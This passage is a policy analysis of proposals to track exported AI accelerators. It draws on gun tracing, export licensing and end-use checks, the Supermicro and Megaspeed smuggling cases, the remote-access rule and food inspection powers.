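In 1999, publicity based on trace data identified a Milwaukee-area shop as the country's leading seller of guns later traced to crimes. In response, the shop stopped selling small, cheap handguns. In *Effects of a Gun Dealer's Change in Sales Practices on the Supply of Guns to Criminals*, Webster, Vernick and Bulzacchelli (2006) found that the number of recently sold guns police recovered from crimes in Milwaukee fell by 44% after the change.

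Webster and colleagues studied the same shop again in *Temporal Association Between Federal Gun Laws and the Diversion of Guns* (2012). In 2003, Congress stopped ATF from releasing trace data to the public and gave dealers some other protections. The number of the shop's guns that police recovered from criminals within a year of sale then rose by 203%.

The study can't establish that secrecy tripled the flow of guns, because the 2003 legislation changed several things at once and the result concerns one unusually prominent shop. The measure of success also comes from tracing, so it depends partly on which guns the police recover and choose to submit.

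Results from other cities are mixed but broadly similar. Chicago sent undercover officers to make illegal purchases from gun dealers and then sued the dealers. The supply of new guns to criminals there fell by about 46%, according to *Effects of Undercover Police Stings of Gun Dealers on the Supply of New Guns to Criminals* (2006), also by Webster and colleagues. They found no significant change in Gary, Indiana, after a similar operation. *Effects of State-Level Firearm Seller Accountability Policies on Firearm Trafficking* (2009), by Webster, Vernick and Bulzacchelli, compared 54 cities. Cities in states that regulated private handgun sales and closely supervised dealers had less trafficking of guns from within the state, although other differences between the states could explain this.

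These studies are some evidence that tracing can identify sellers whose goods keep ending up in the wrong hands. They are much weaker evidence that tracing alone is a deterrent, because the large falls in Milwaukee and Chicago came after someone put pressure on particular dealers. Regulators could use chip records the same way, by counting the missing chips each reseller handled and checking the resellers with the highest counts first.

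### The privacy bargain

Congress allows gun tracing but restricts the data the government can collect. The Firearms Owners' Protection Act of 1986 bars new regulations that would move dealers' records to a government facility or create "any system of registration of firearms, firearms owners, or firearms transactions or dispositions," as Senator Chuck Grassley quoted it to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. ATF's annual funding law separately forbids the agency to spend money on consolidating or centralizing dealers' records.

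Neither restriction is absolute. GAO's 1996 *Federal Firearms Licensee Data* interpreted the 1986 provision as limiting only what ATF can require by regulation. GAO thought the spending clause was a separate restriction, but that it did not necessarily bar ATF from combining some dealer records in a database it needed for a specific duty. This kind of reasoning has allowed the archive of closed dealers' records to continue.

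Gun-rights groups fear that a registry would lead to confiscation. Parsons (2026), in *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable*, written for the gun-control group Everytown, calls that fear unfounded and says staff can search the closed-dealer archive by serial number but not by name. In 2016, GAO described the archive as images that nobody could search. If both descriptions are right, the archive has become easier to search over ten years, but staff still can't search it by name, which is the limit gun owners care about most.

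The second Milwaukee study examined the limits that Congress passed in 2003, which are named after Todd Tiahrt, then a Republican congressman from Kansas. Police and prosecutors can still obtain trace data for an investigation. The public generally can't, and later versions also kept most of the data out of civil lawsuits. The limits protect gun dealers from embarrassment and litigation at least as much as they protect gun owners' privacy. A ranking of shops seems to have changed behavior in Milwaukee, and such a ranking doesn't need to name any customers.

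The best evidence on misuse is GAO's *Firearms Data* (2016). ATF had 25 firearms data systems, 16 of which contained information about retail buyers. GAO examined four of the systems used in tracing and found that two had not always complied with the ban on centralizing records. In one, ATF kept closed dealers' electronic records on a single server of its own. In the other, it ran a program from 2007 to 2009 that broke the ban, and it didn't delete the data until March 2016.

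GAO also found breaches of ATF's privacy policies. A technical defect let agents see buyers' information that policy barred them from seeing. In another system, which holds reports of people buying several handguns within five business days, ATF had kept more than 10,000 names past its two-year limit. ATF agreed with all three of GAO's recommendations but did not finish carrying them out until January 2020, partly because a lawsuit had required it to preserve the records.

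GAO found that ATF centralized records it shouldn't have, kept some too long and gave too many employees access. GAO's summary doesn't describe anyone using the data to harass gun owners or take their guns. ATF's failures are fairly ordinary for an agency with a large database, and they came to light because Congress had set specific limits and asked an outside auditor to check whether ATF followed them.

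Retention periods have also changed repeatedly. Dealers had to keep sales records permanently until 1985, then for 20 years, and permanently again from 2022. In 2026, ATF proposed reducing the period to 20 or 30 years and destroying its own archived records at the same age, partly to ease fears of a registry. Parsons notes that more than 50,000 traces in 2025 used closed dealers' records that were over 20 years old. Each change came through an agency regulation, so a drafter who wants chip records deleted after a fixed time should put the period in the statute.

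### How the rule came to cover gun kits

In the 2022 regulation that restored permanent records, ATF also interpreted the 1968 Act's definition of a firearm to include some kits and partly finished frames that people use to make their own guns. Sellers of these kits and frames therefore had to follow the rules on serial numbers, licenses and background checks. Kit makers and gun owners sued, arguing that ATF had gone beyond what Congress wrote.

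In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the regulation 7–2. The Act covers a weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire, and Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, reasoned that at least some kits clearly qualify. He cited one that someone with no experience of it had turned into a gun in 21 minutes with common tools. The challengers had attacked the whole regulation, so such kits were enough to defeat their challenge. The Court left open whether the Act covers kits that need much more work, and the decision does not prevent a later administration from changing the regulation.

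This expanded the system's coverage, but in a fairly defensible way. ATF, rather than Congress, made the change in response to an obvious gap. The public could comment beforehand, and the people affected got a ruling from the Supreme Court. But over the same decades, Congress kept adding restrictions on what ATF could do with its records. Gun tracing is therefore weak evidence that an identification system inevitably grows into general surveillance.

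The Chip Security Act has a similarly flexible definition. Huizenga's June text covers chips and computers in several export-control categories and "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items." The phrase would stop a seller from avoiding the law through a trivial redesign, but it leaves Commerce to decide what counts as similar.

Chip companies would have less opportunity to challenge such a decision than the kit makers had. The VanDerStok plaintiffs sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make rules and courts review them. The June text adopts the procedures of the Export Control Reform Act, which exempts export-control decisions from most of that law, including its provisions on judicial review. The text requires public consultation, and companies could still bring constitutional claims, but courts might never fully hear a dispute over whether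 Commerce had interpreted the definition too broadly.

### From an engraved number to a secret key

A chip can prove its identity through attestation with its secret key, which a gun can't do with its serial number. That would prevent most copying errors and make it much harder to pass off one chip as another. Wrong details and damaged or incomplete numbers together stopped just under 10% of the gun traces. A key would not help with the further 5% that failed because a company's record was missing.

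The key also can't help an inspector who opens a crate of unpowered chips. The inspector needs a printed number, which smugglers can copy onto a dummy, as prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case. A sensible rule would therefore require both a printed number and a key, along with a manufacturer's record linking them. Gun law treats the frame or receiver as the firearm because an owner can replace most of the other parts. Similarly, a chip rule would need to require the key to be in the accelerator itself, because a holder can move accelerators between servers.

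In other ways the chip trade should be much easier to document. The United States has 21,367 licensed gun manufacturers and 46,072 dealers, not counting pawnbrokers. A few companies design nearly all the controlled accelerators, and nobody can make a modern one at home. Avellar and Grunewald name three major distributors: TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. Below them are many small resellers around the world. As with guns, the record becomes unreliable at about the point where the goods leave companies that have a license or a reputation to lose.

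American law controls resold chips more strictly than resold guns, at least on paper. A private gun seller has no federal duty to record a sale, while American export rules still apply to a chip after a foreign company buys it. A reseller in Malaysia that ships the chip to a forbidden buyer has broken American law. But Avellar and Grunewald note that Nvidia and the server makers aren't responsible for what happens after resale unless they knew about the planned diversion, and ignoring warning signs can count as knowing. Punishing the reseller may require extradition, and obtaining the reseller's records may require help from its government.

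The comparison is weakest at the first step, because a gun trace starts when police have the gun. American officials are unlikely to get the chance to read the serial number on a smuggled chip running in a data center in Shenzhen. To identify chips without recovering them, regulators must require holders to show periodically, through location checks or inspections, that they still have their chips.

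It also has to work faster. A gun trace that succeeds 2.9 years after the sale can still help to solve a murder, but an accelerator found that late has probably done much of its most valuable work, because newer models will have overtaken it. Crime guns are concentrated among recent sales. Nobody knows whether diverted chips follow the same pattern, but the first months after delivery and the first resale seem the most sensible times for extra checks.

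Closed businesses would also be a harder problem for chips than for guns. ATF can complete almost half of its traces from closed dealers' records because those dealers were licensed and had to hand over their files. A shell company created to smuggle chips is unlikely to hand over its records before it disappears. A chip rule should require the seller to report a transfer before the chips leave, so that regulators can question the company while it still exists.

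### A federal record of exported chips

The June text would allow the kind of central list that Congress has forbidden for ordinary guns. The Secretary of Commerce "may" keep a record of covered chips, including each one's location and current end user. The Secretary could demand information for the record from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the chips.

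| | Ordinary guns | Exported chips under the June text |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the records | Manufacturers, distributors and dealers; ATF for closed dealers | Commerce, if it chooses |
| What they connect | A serial number and a retail buyer | A chip, its location and its current end user |
| After a private resale | Usually nothing | Commerce can demand updated information |
| Time limit | Permanent since 2022; ATF proposes 20 or 30 years | None in the text |
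| Release to the public | Mostly prohibited by the Tiahrt limits | Confidential under export law, with an exception for the national interest |

The federal government does keep a central registry of some weapons. Under the National Firearms Act of 1934, it registers machine guns, silencers, short-barreled rifles and certain other weapons by owner. In fiscal 2025, ATF processed registrations covering about 5.8 million weapons. American law therefore already has a central registry for weapons that Congress considers especially dangerous, while records of other guns are scattered. Supporters of a chip record could fairly argue that data-center accelerators are comparable to the weapons in the central registry, since the rule would not cover other chips.

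Most of the principled objections to a gun registry don't apply to companies abroad. Foreign companies have no right to possess American accelerators comparable to individuals' Second Amendment right to own guns. Businesses also have weaker privacy claims than people do, and a buyer of licensed goods has accepted conditions on those goods. The record would still include American firms, such as a US cloud company with a data center in Johor Bahru, because the exemption for chips inside the United States depends on the chips' location, not their owner.

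The text should define "end-user" but doesn't. Export regulations normally use the term for the person or company abroad that receives and ultimately uses the goods, which here would be the company running the data center. If Commerce applied it to everyone who rents computing time there, a list of a few thousand businesses could become a record of their customers, and the privacy objection would be much stronger.

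Even with the narrower meaning, commercial and physical security would be a concern, because a complete list would show where American accelerators are across the world and how many each site has. Competitors, thieves and hostile governments would all want it. Judging by GAO's findings, the most likely problems are excessive retention and careless access. The June text sets no deletion date, and its instruction to prioritize reducing confidentiality risks applies only to the enhanced mechanisms that might follow.

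A record of chips could also revive the fear of confiscation, this time by remote shutdown. To seize registered guns, officials would have to go from house to house. If chips had a remote shutdown feature, officials could use the record to identify which machines to turn off. The bill doesn't direct Commerce to require such a feature, but if a legislature created one later, the record would already exist. That legislature could reduce the danger by forbidding the use of the record for shutdown orders without separate legal authority.

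Commerce might avoid a central list by copying the gun system, in which companies keep the data and officials ask about one serial number at a time. Officials could then learn who bought a particular chip, but not which chips have gone missing. BIS already has some of the information. According to Avellar and Grunewald, license applications and export filings give quantities and end users, but they show total past shipments, not what a site holds now. Foreign data centers that BIS has approved in advance under its Validated End User program must already keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

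A smaller central record might be enough. It could contain each chip's identity, the country where it should be and the company responsible for it. That company would keep the street address and rack position, and BIS would ask for them only when a chip missed a check or an inspector needed to visit. Commerce could still count missing chips by country and reseller, and someone who stole the database would not get the addresses of all the sites.

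## Licensing exports and checking where they went

Export licensing already governs AI chips, so its record shows directly how well a new chip rule might work.

### How the law follows a chip

Suppose an American company wants to sell a rack of accelerators to a cloud company in Malaysia. Under the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers, the sale goes roughly like this:

1. The exporter classifies the goods. Advanced accelerators have the number 3A090 on the control list, and computers that contain them have the number 4A090.
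2. The exporter works out from the number, the destination and the buyer whether it needs a license. If so, it applies to BIS, which can approve, refuse or approve with conditions.
3. The buyer signs an end-use statement, which names the user and the purpose and normally includes a promise not to send the goods elsewhere without permission.
4. The exporter files the details of the shipment electronically before the goods leave.
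5. BIS may send an official to confirm that the buyer is genuine or, after delivery, that the goods are where they should be. This is an end-use check.

Until recently, much of the trade didn't need a license. Exporters could generally sell to a company in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand without one unless the company had its headquarters or parent in a restricted country such as China. The law forbade the buyer to send the chips on to China, but no licensing officer had reviewed the buyer before the sale. On November 19, 2026, BIS began requiring licenses for those three countries, Indonesia and Brazil, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction.

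BIS can also attach conditions to a license. For some advanced chips sold to China, a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register limits total shipments to half of what the seller ships to American customers. The Chinese buyer must also screen its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. The think tank CNAS pointed out in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that BIS could use the same power to make foreign owners prove periodically that their chips are not in China. BIS could therefore require location checks as a license condition for the five newly covered countries, even if Congress does not pass the Chip Security Act.

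Export law formally reaches further than the other three precedents. It still applies to chips after they are resold abroad, and the foreign direct product rule extends it to goods that were never in the United States. That rule covers a foreign-made item if the item is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it was made in a factory whose essential equipment is a direct product of such technology or software. The rule is very important for accelerators because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most of them.

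The Entity List adds control over particular buyers by naming companies and institutions that need a license even for goods that others in the same country can buy freely. It works well against a large laboratory or manufacturer that can't easily change its name, but badly against smugglers, who can register a new company in a few days.

BIS can impose civil penalties on foreign companies by itself, without an extradition, as Avellar and Grunewald explain. Losing access to American goods is probably a stronger sanction for an established company, but a shell company that expects to disappear has little to lose from either.

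### Visits that need permission

BIS officials have no police powers in other countries. They can inspect a data center in Malaysia only if the Malaysian government allows the visit and the company lets them in. If a license requires cooperation, a company that refuses can be denied future licenses.

China has been the hardest case. For years, its government delayed or refused many checks, and BIS could do little about it. In October 2022, BIS set two deadlines. If a host government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which makes it harder for the company to buy American goods. After another 60 days, BIS can begin moving the company to the Entity List. By December 2022, China had allowed enough visits for BIS to take about 25 Chinese companies off the Unverified List. Russia kept blocking checks, and BIS moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List.

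Pressure can secure access for inspectors when a government wants its companies to keep trading. But these checks covered known buyers of lawful exports, not smugglers. For AI chips, the most important visits are in the countries the chips pass through, whose governments must decide how much American inspection to accept.

BIS also has few inspectors. It had roughly 600 staff in the mid-2020s, including about a dozen export control officers posted abroad, and in 2024 a single officer in Singapore covered Southeast Asia. BIS completed about 1,500 end-use checks in fiscal year 2023, then a record, across everything it controls, from machine tools to aircraft parts.

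In June 2025, CNAS put BIS's annual budget at $191 million, of which about $55 million was for enforcement. Enforcement funding had fallen in real terms even though BIS had taken on new work after Russia invaded Ukraine and the chip controls began. CNAS estimated that smugglers had probably made more than twice that sum in profit from just three reported cases. The administration asked Congress for $313 million for fiscal 2026 and $450 million for 2027. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the larger sum would close the gap.

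CNAS proposed some improvements that don't need more inspectors. It recommended rewarding whistleblowers, on the model of a Securities and Exchange Commission program that has led to at least $7 billion in penalties since 2011. Large-scale smuggling requires brokers, warehouse workers and accountants, any of whom might report it for a share of the fine. CNAS also proposed that sellers notify BIS whenever a controlled chip changes owner, a requirement it thinks existing law already allows.

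### What happened when Congress required a visit to every computer

Congress has already tried requiring officials to check powerful computers after export. In the mid-1990s, the Clinton administration loosened controls on high-performance computers. Silicon Graphics, an American manufacturer, then sold machines to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. A Sun Microsystems computer sold through Hong Kong turned up at a military institute in Changsha, China, and was returned to the United States in 1997.

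In response, Congress used the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1998 to require the Commerce Department to check every computer above a set speed after it was shipped to any of about 50 countries, including China, India, Russia and Israel. The Chip Security Act would require something similar, except that the earlier law relied on visits.

GAO found in 1998 that such visits could detect or deter the physical diversion of a computer, but that they didn't show how it was used. Checking its use would have required examining the data inside, which is intrusive and takes expertise, and the user could still conceal sensitive work. In December 2000, GAO called the whole system for controlling these computers ineffective, partly because a country could link many permitted machines to get the power of a forbidden one.

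GAO's fullest assessment was *Post-Shipment Verification Provides Limited Assurance That Dual-Use Items Are Being Properly Used* (2004), which covered all civilian goods with military uses. Between fiscal years 2000 and 2002, the Commerce Department approved 7,680 licenses for countries of concern and completed post-shipment checks on 428 of them, or about one in 18. GAO also found three weaknesses in the checks themselves:

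- Officials often didn't check whether the buyer was obeying the license conditions. Many lacked the technical training to do so, and some buyers didn't know what the conditions were.
- Some governments, most notably China's, restricted access to the sites.
- A bad result had little effect on later decisions, so a company that failed a check could still get another license.

The third weakness is the easiest to fix by law. A chip rule could bar BIS from approving further shipments to a company with an unresolved failure. Fixing the first depends partly on training and partly on how the conditions are written. In an afternoon, a visitor can check a condition that chips with certain serial numbers stay at a certain address, but not a condition that the buyer never assist a foreign military.

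Exported AI chips are easier to check in one respect than high-performance computers were in the 1990s. Those computers were scattered among universities, banks, oil companies and government offices, while a single modern data center can hold tens of thousands of accelerators, so one visit can cover a large part of a country's imports. But inspectors at a big site can check a sample at best, and the people who run the site have a lot of money at stake in the result.

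### The Supermicro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment alleging that people connected with the server maker Supermicro had fooled inspectors from the company and the government. The defendants were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice president; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker.

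According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the defendants arranged for a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers between 2024 and 2025, roughly 13 times BIS's annual budget at the time. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

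Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious as the orders grew, so they put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases so that Company-1 would appear to have enough data-center space for everything it was buying.

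For an audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers, which were nonworking replicas of Supermicro's products. They allegedly reused some of the dummies in December, when Commerce Department officials were due to make a post-shipment check. Before the visit, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial number stickers and move them onto the dummies and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the work. Avellar and Grunewald note that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

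Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods out of the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The plea establishes Sun's guilt on those counts, but it doesn't prove every detail in the indictment or anything against the other two defendants. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026), and Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced them.

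Supermicro itself is not a defendant. Gerut (2026) reported in *Fortune* that an investigation led by the company's board found no evidence that current senior managers knew about the alleged scheme. That finding is limited evidence, because the company chose the investigators and it doesn't cover managers who have since left.

The Justice Department describes the December staging as an attempt to pass the inspection, which doesn't tell us whether the officials believed what they saw. Either way, inspectors need to do more than match printed serial numbers to a list. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that they test whether the equipment works, look for damaged labels and check the identity of the people showing them around. Attestation would be a stronger check, because an inspector could choose a few racks and have each accelerator sign a fresh challenge on the spot, which an empty case can't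 do. With attestation, inspectors would also treat a warehouse full of unpowered boxes as unresolved until the owner plugged them in.

Inspections can also come too late. If the allegations are true, half a billion dollars' worth of servers left in about three weeks, and the government visited seven months later. Even a perfect inspection in December would have exposed the scheme without recovering those servers. Because insiders allegedly took part, regulators should also be careful with company statements. A rule that accepts them should require a signature from someone outside sales and let BIS see any shipment holds that managers have overruled.

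### Megaspeed

American officials did get inside in the investigation of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, so the case tests a different part of the system. The main public account of what they did is the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), which the two departments issued on November 16 in response to press coverage.

Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025, it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officers carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The departments did not disclose what the agents found.

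Singapore began its own investigation in February 2025 into possible false declarations about server purchases (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026, *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*). This may explain why the joint visit was possible. A host government is more likely to help when it suspects someone has broken its laws, so a chip rule would work better if countries such as Singapore and Malaysia also outlawed false statements about a chip's destination.

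According to CBS News, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Senator Warren at the Senate hearing on December 3 that he didn't recall anyone in the federal government questioning him about chip smuggling. Commerce sent its 2025 request for records to the company, so his answer is compatible with the official timeline. Still, it suggests that the investigation into smuggling of Nvidia's chips had not reached the company's top leadership.

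On December 8, the Justice Department unsealed an indictment alleging that a Chinese electronics executive working on Megaspeed's behalf had conspired to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). Huang had testified five days earlier that he didn't believe Megaspeed had diverted any, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

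About a year and a half passed between the on-site check and the unsealing, and that delay is the most useful fact for someone designing a rule. Prosecutors need time to build a case that will stand up in court, but a regulator deciding whether to allow the next shipment doesn't need that much proof. In this case, Nvidia cut off supply in the month of the check. A public rule could let BIS suspend deliveries to a buyer while it investigates, with a deadline and a right of appeal, so that stopping supply doesn't depend on the seller.

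By mid-November 2026, the administration had charged 17 people in six investigations of chip smuggling, according to the joint statement. The charges show that prosecutors can bring cases across borders, but not how much smuggling those cases deter. More charges could mean better enforcement or more smuggling, and probably mean both.

### Trackers hidden in shipments

American authorities have also tracked chips secretly. Reuters' *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments* cites two people with direct knowledge of the practice, who said officials hide trackers in selected shipments they consider likely to go to China. Five people in the server business also knew of trackers in shipments from manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro. Two of the five said that one 2024 shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones in the packaging and inside the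 servers.

All of these sources are anonymous, and Reuters couldn't establish how often officials use the trackers. Investigators have used trackers for decades to follow other controlled goods, including airplane parts.

A hidden tracker can locate chips while they are in crates without power, when network timing can't. It can also follow a shipment whose buyer never intends to connect the chips to an approved server. But a tracker needs a battery, works only until somebody finds it, and would be impractical for a million chips. Investigators also have to know which shipment to track.

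The selective approach protects privacy better because officials track only shipments they already have reason to suspect, whereas a general location rule applies to every holder, including honest ones. Its disadvantage is that the tracking is secret. A buyer who finds a tracker inside a server cannot tell who put it there or what else it does, and a foreign government can plausibly present it as proof that American hardware is unsafe. A published rule that limits what a location check collects might reassure lawful customers more than a secret program, even though it covers far more of them.

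### From encryption to AI chips

BIS and its predecessors have repeatedly extended export controls, sometimes in response to evasion and sometimes to serve a new purpose. Some powers have also stayed in place or widened without anyone making a new case for them.

Encryption is the best-known example of overreach. Until 1996, the United States classified strong encryption software as a weapon and controlled its export. In the early 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper about it. The State Department told him he needed a license. Bernstein sued in 1995, arguing that source code is speech and that the government can't require a license to publish it.

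A federal district court agreed, and in 1999 so did two of three judges on an appeals panel. The full appeals court then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the court could decide, so Bernstein left no binding appellate precedent. The case applies poorly to accelerators, which are hardware, but it would matter if export rules again covered AI models.

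The encryption controls began as a plausible way to keep foreign armies and spies from hiding their messages, but by the 1990s they also applied to ordinary software for banking and online shopping. In 1996, the Clinton administration used export licenses to influence product design, allowing companies to export stronger encryption if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover users' keys. Some manufacturers preferred to sell the same product at home and abroad, so conditions on exports could also affect American buyers. The same could happen if licenses required a tracking or shutdown feature in exported chips, even if the rule exempted chips inside the United States.

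Earlier controls on China mostly concerned military users and particular weapons technologies, but the October 2022 chip rule restricted a general-purpose technology for a whole country. In a 2024 rule in the Federal Register, BIS gave military and surveillance uses, including electronic warfare and radar, as the reason. But someone who uses the same chips to develop medicines in Shanghai needs a license too. Supporters reply that officials can't reliably separate civilian from military computing after delivery, as GAO found in the 1990s.

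The October 2023 expansion was mainly a response to avoidance of the 2022 limits. Nvidia had designed the A800 and H800 for China with slower connections between chips, which kept them just within those limits. This was legal, but the control would not have stayed effective for long if a manufacturer could escape it by changing one specification. BIS changed the limits to cover both chips and extended licensing to more countries through which chips might reach China.

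The AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, partly to stop diversion through third countries. It also controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some advanced closed AI models, as Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes. The rule would also have served a new purpose by influencing which countries could build large data centers at all.

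In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but BIS didn't formally withdraw most of it until November 2026. BIS dropped the control on model weights. It kept the worldwide version of the foreign direct product rule, Morrison Foerster notes. Export controls can therefore shrink, but here a broad extension of jurisdiction outlasted the policy that introduced it. This is a fairly clear instance of drift, although BIS at least decided openly to keep the extension.

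The revenue deal of August 2025 is the hardest change to defend as export control. Nvidia and the chipmaker AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licenses. The payment did nothing to reduce any danger the chips posed to national security, and if they posed none, there was little reason to withhold the licenses. Supporters could say the payment made the sales less profitable and gave the public a share of the proceeds. But its purpose was new, Congress had not approved it, and it faced obvious legal objections. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act bars fees for license applications.

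### The remote-access rule

The most recent expansion concerns renting computing power. In 2009 and again in 2014, BIS took the position that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that couldn't buy accelerators could therefore lawfully rent thousands of them in Malaysia.

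The rule announced on November 16, 2026 narrows this exception. Suppliers need a license to supply advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides the computing power of more than about 760 Nvidia H100 chips to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another arms-embargoed country. The exact limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a US measure that weights a chip's arithmetic speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work among linked data centers, and the rule also applies when a data center takes on such customers after the chips arrive.

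Operators already serving these customers have 90 days from November 19 to obtain a license, or they may "face future export restrictions." Morrison Foerster says some of BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier arrangements are contestable, which is understandable given the 2009 and 2014 opinions.

BIS presented the rule as a way to stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions (2026, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*). That is a fair description of the policy problem, though most of the renting was legal. The purpose is the same as in 2022, but the activity is new. Others had argued for such a change well before the Nvidia scandal. The Washington think tank CSIS, for example, recommended in *The Architecture of AI Leadership* that cloud companies verify high-risk customers as banks do. But the timing was also political.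 *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described the rule as the first policy response to the scandal.

This expansion has a greater effect on what companies and officials learn than any location check would. The new rule requires data center operators to find out who their large customers are, who ultimately owns them and how much computing they use, and operators would give BIS much of this information in a license application. They don't have to read their customers' data. A later rule about what customers compute would be a much larger step and should require separate approval from Congress.

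### Speed, consent and capacity

Section by section, the recent chip controls have followed a similar procedure: BIS puts a rule into force and takes most comments afterward.

| Change | When it took effect | When the public could comment |
|---|---|---|
| Chip rule, October 2022 | In stages, within two weeks of release | Mostly afterward |
| Expanded chip rule, October 2023 | A month after release | Until a month after it took effect |
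| AI diffusion rule, January 2025 | January 13, with most duties due from May 15 | Until May 15 |
| Revenue deal, August 2025 | By agreement with the companies | No formal opportunity |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | November 19 | Until January 19, 2027 |

BIS has a good reason to move quickly, because Chinese buyers would stockpile if it announced a control six months ahead. But that doesn't justify leaving an interim rule in place indefinitely, or issuing no rule at all, as in the revenue deal. Congress could let BIS act at once but make each expansion expire after, say, a year unless BIS has answered the comments and issued a final rule.

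The case for continuing to expand the rules is fairly strong. Chip designs change every year, and so do the ways around the rules. A law that listed particular products and could not be adjusted would soon control mainly obsolete ones. BIS closed real gaps in 2023 and 2026, and leaving them open would have put companies that followed the spirit of the rules at a disadvantage to competitors that did not.

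However, CSIS warns that foreign buyers may turn to suppliers they see as more neutral if American products come with too many controls. It compares chips with the F-35 fighter, which some allied governments have reconsidered partly because they worry about American control through its software. Buyers now have few good alternatives to the most advanced accelerators, so this is more of a long-term risk. Frequent policy reversals probably add to that risk. A Malaysian company planning a data center in early 2025 faced a worldwide licensing rule in January, a promise in May not to enforce it, and a new license requirement 18 months later.

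The more immediate problem is capacity. Every expansion of the controls gives BIS more applications to read, more buyers to investigate and more sites to visit. If its staff doesn't grow at the same rate, each buyer is less likely to get a visit, and a rule that looks stricter can be easier to break. The November rule added a new class of customers and five countries, including three of the main places where diversion is a concern. Any bill that extends the controls again should state how many checks BIS must carry out each year and fund them.

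## Inspecting the facility: the food inspection precedent

Congress has already tried setting an annual number of food inspections by law. Food regulation is also the most familiar case of officials routinely entering private businesses without suspecting anyone of a crime. The United States has two food inspection systems that work very differently.

The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the Department of Agriculture (USDA), covers meat, poultry and some egg products. A plant needs a "grant of inspection" before it opens and cannot operate without government inspectors. In a slaughterhouse, inspectors examine every carcass. In a plant that only processes meat, an inspector comes at least once per shift.

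The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates nearly 80% of the food supply, including produce, dairy and most seafood. A company registers its site with the FDA and can then operate for years without seeing an inspector. The Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 requires the FDA to visit high-risk American sites at least once every three years and others at least once every five. About 75,000 American sites and 125,000 foreign ones are subject to inspection.

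The FDA's system is the more realistic model for chips, because constant inspection would mean posting American officials permanently in data centers abroad, which few host governments would accept.

### What inspectors may see, copy, detain and shut down

| Power | FDA food sites | Meat and poultry plants |
|---|---|---|
| See | Premises, equipment and materials, at reasonable times | Every part of the plant, day or night |
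| Copy | Food-safety plans, and wider records if the FDA reasonably believes a food could cause serious harm | Business and safety records |
| Detain | Suspect food, for up to 30 days | Suspect meat, for up to 20 days |
| Shut down | Suspend the site's registration if its food is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death | Withdraw the inspectors, which halts the plant |

The FDA's emergency power over records excludes recipes, prices, research and personnel files. A chip rule could similarly exclude model weights, training data and customers' files, because an inspector who is counting chips doesn't need them. Avellar and Grunewald list what the inspector needs in advance: the export license, the end-use statement, an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, and shipping and receiving logs. They also want the names and credentials of everyone who will show the inspector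 around.

Many data centers rent space to several companies, so an inspector checking one tenant may walk past other tenants' equipment. The rule should limit the inspection to the racks that hold licensed chips.

### What became of the inspection targets

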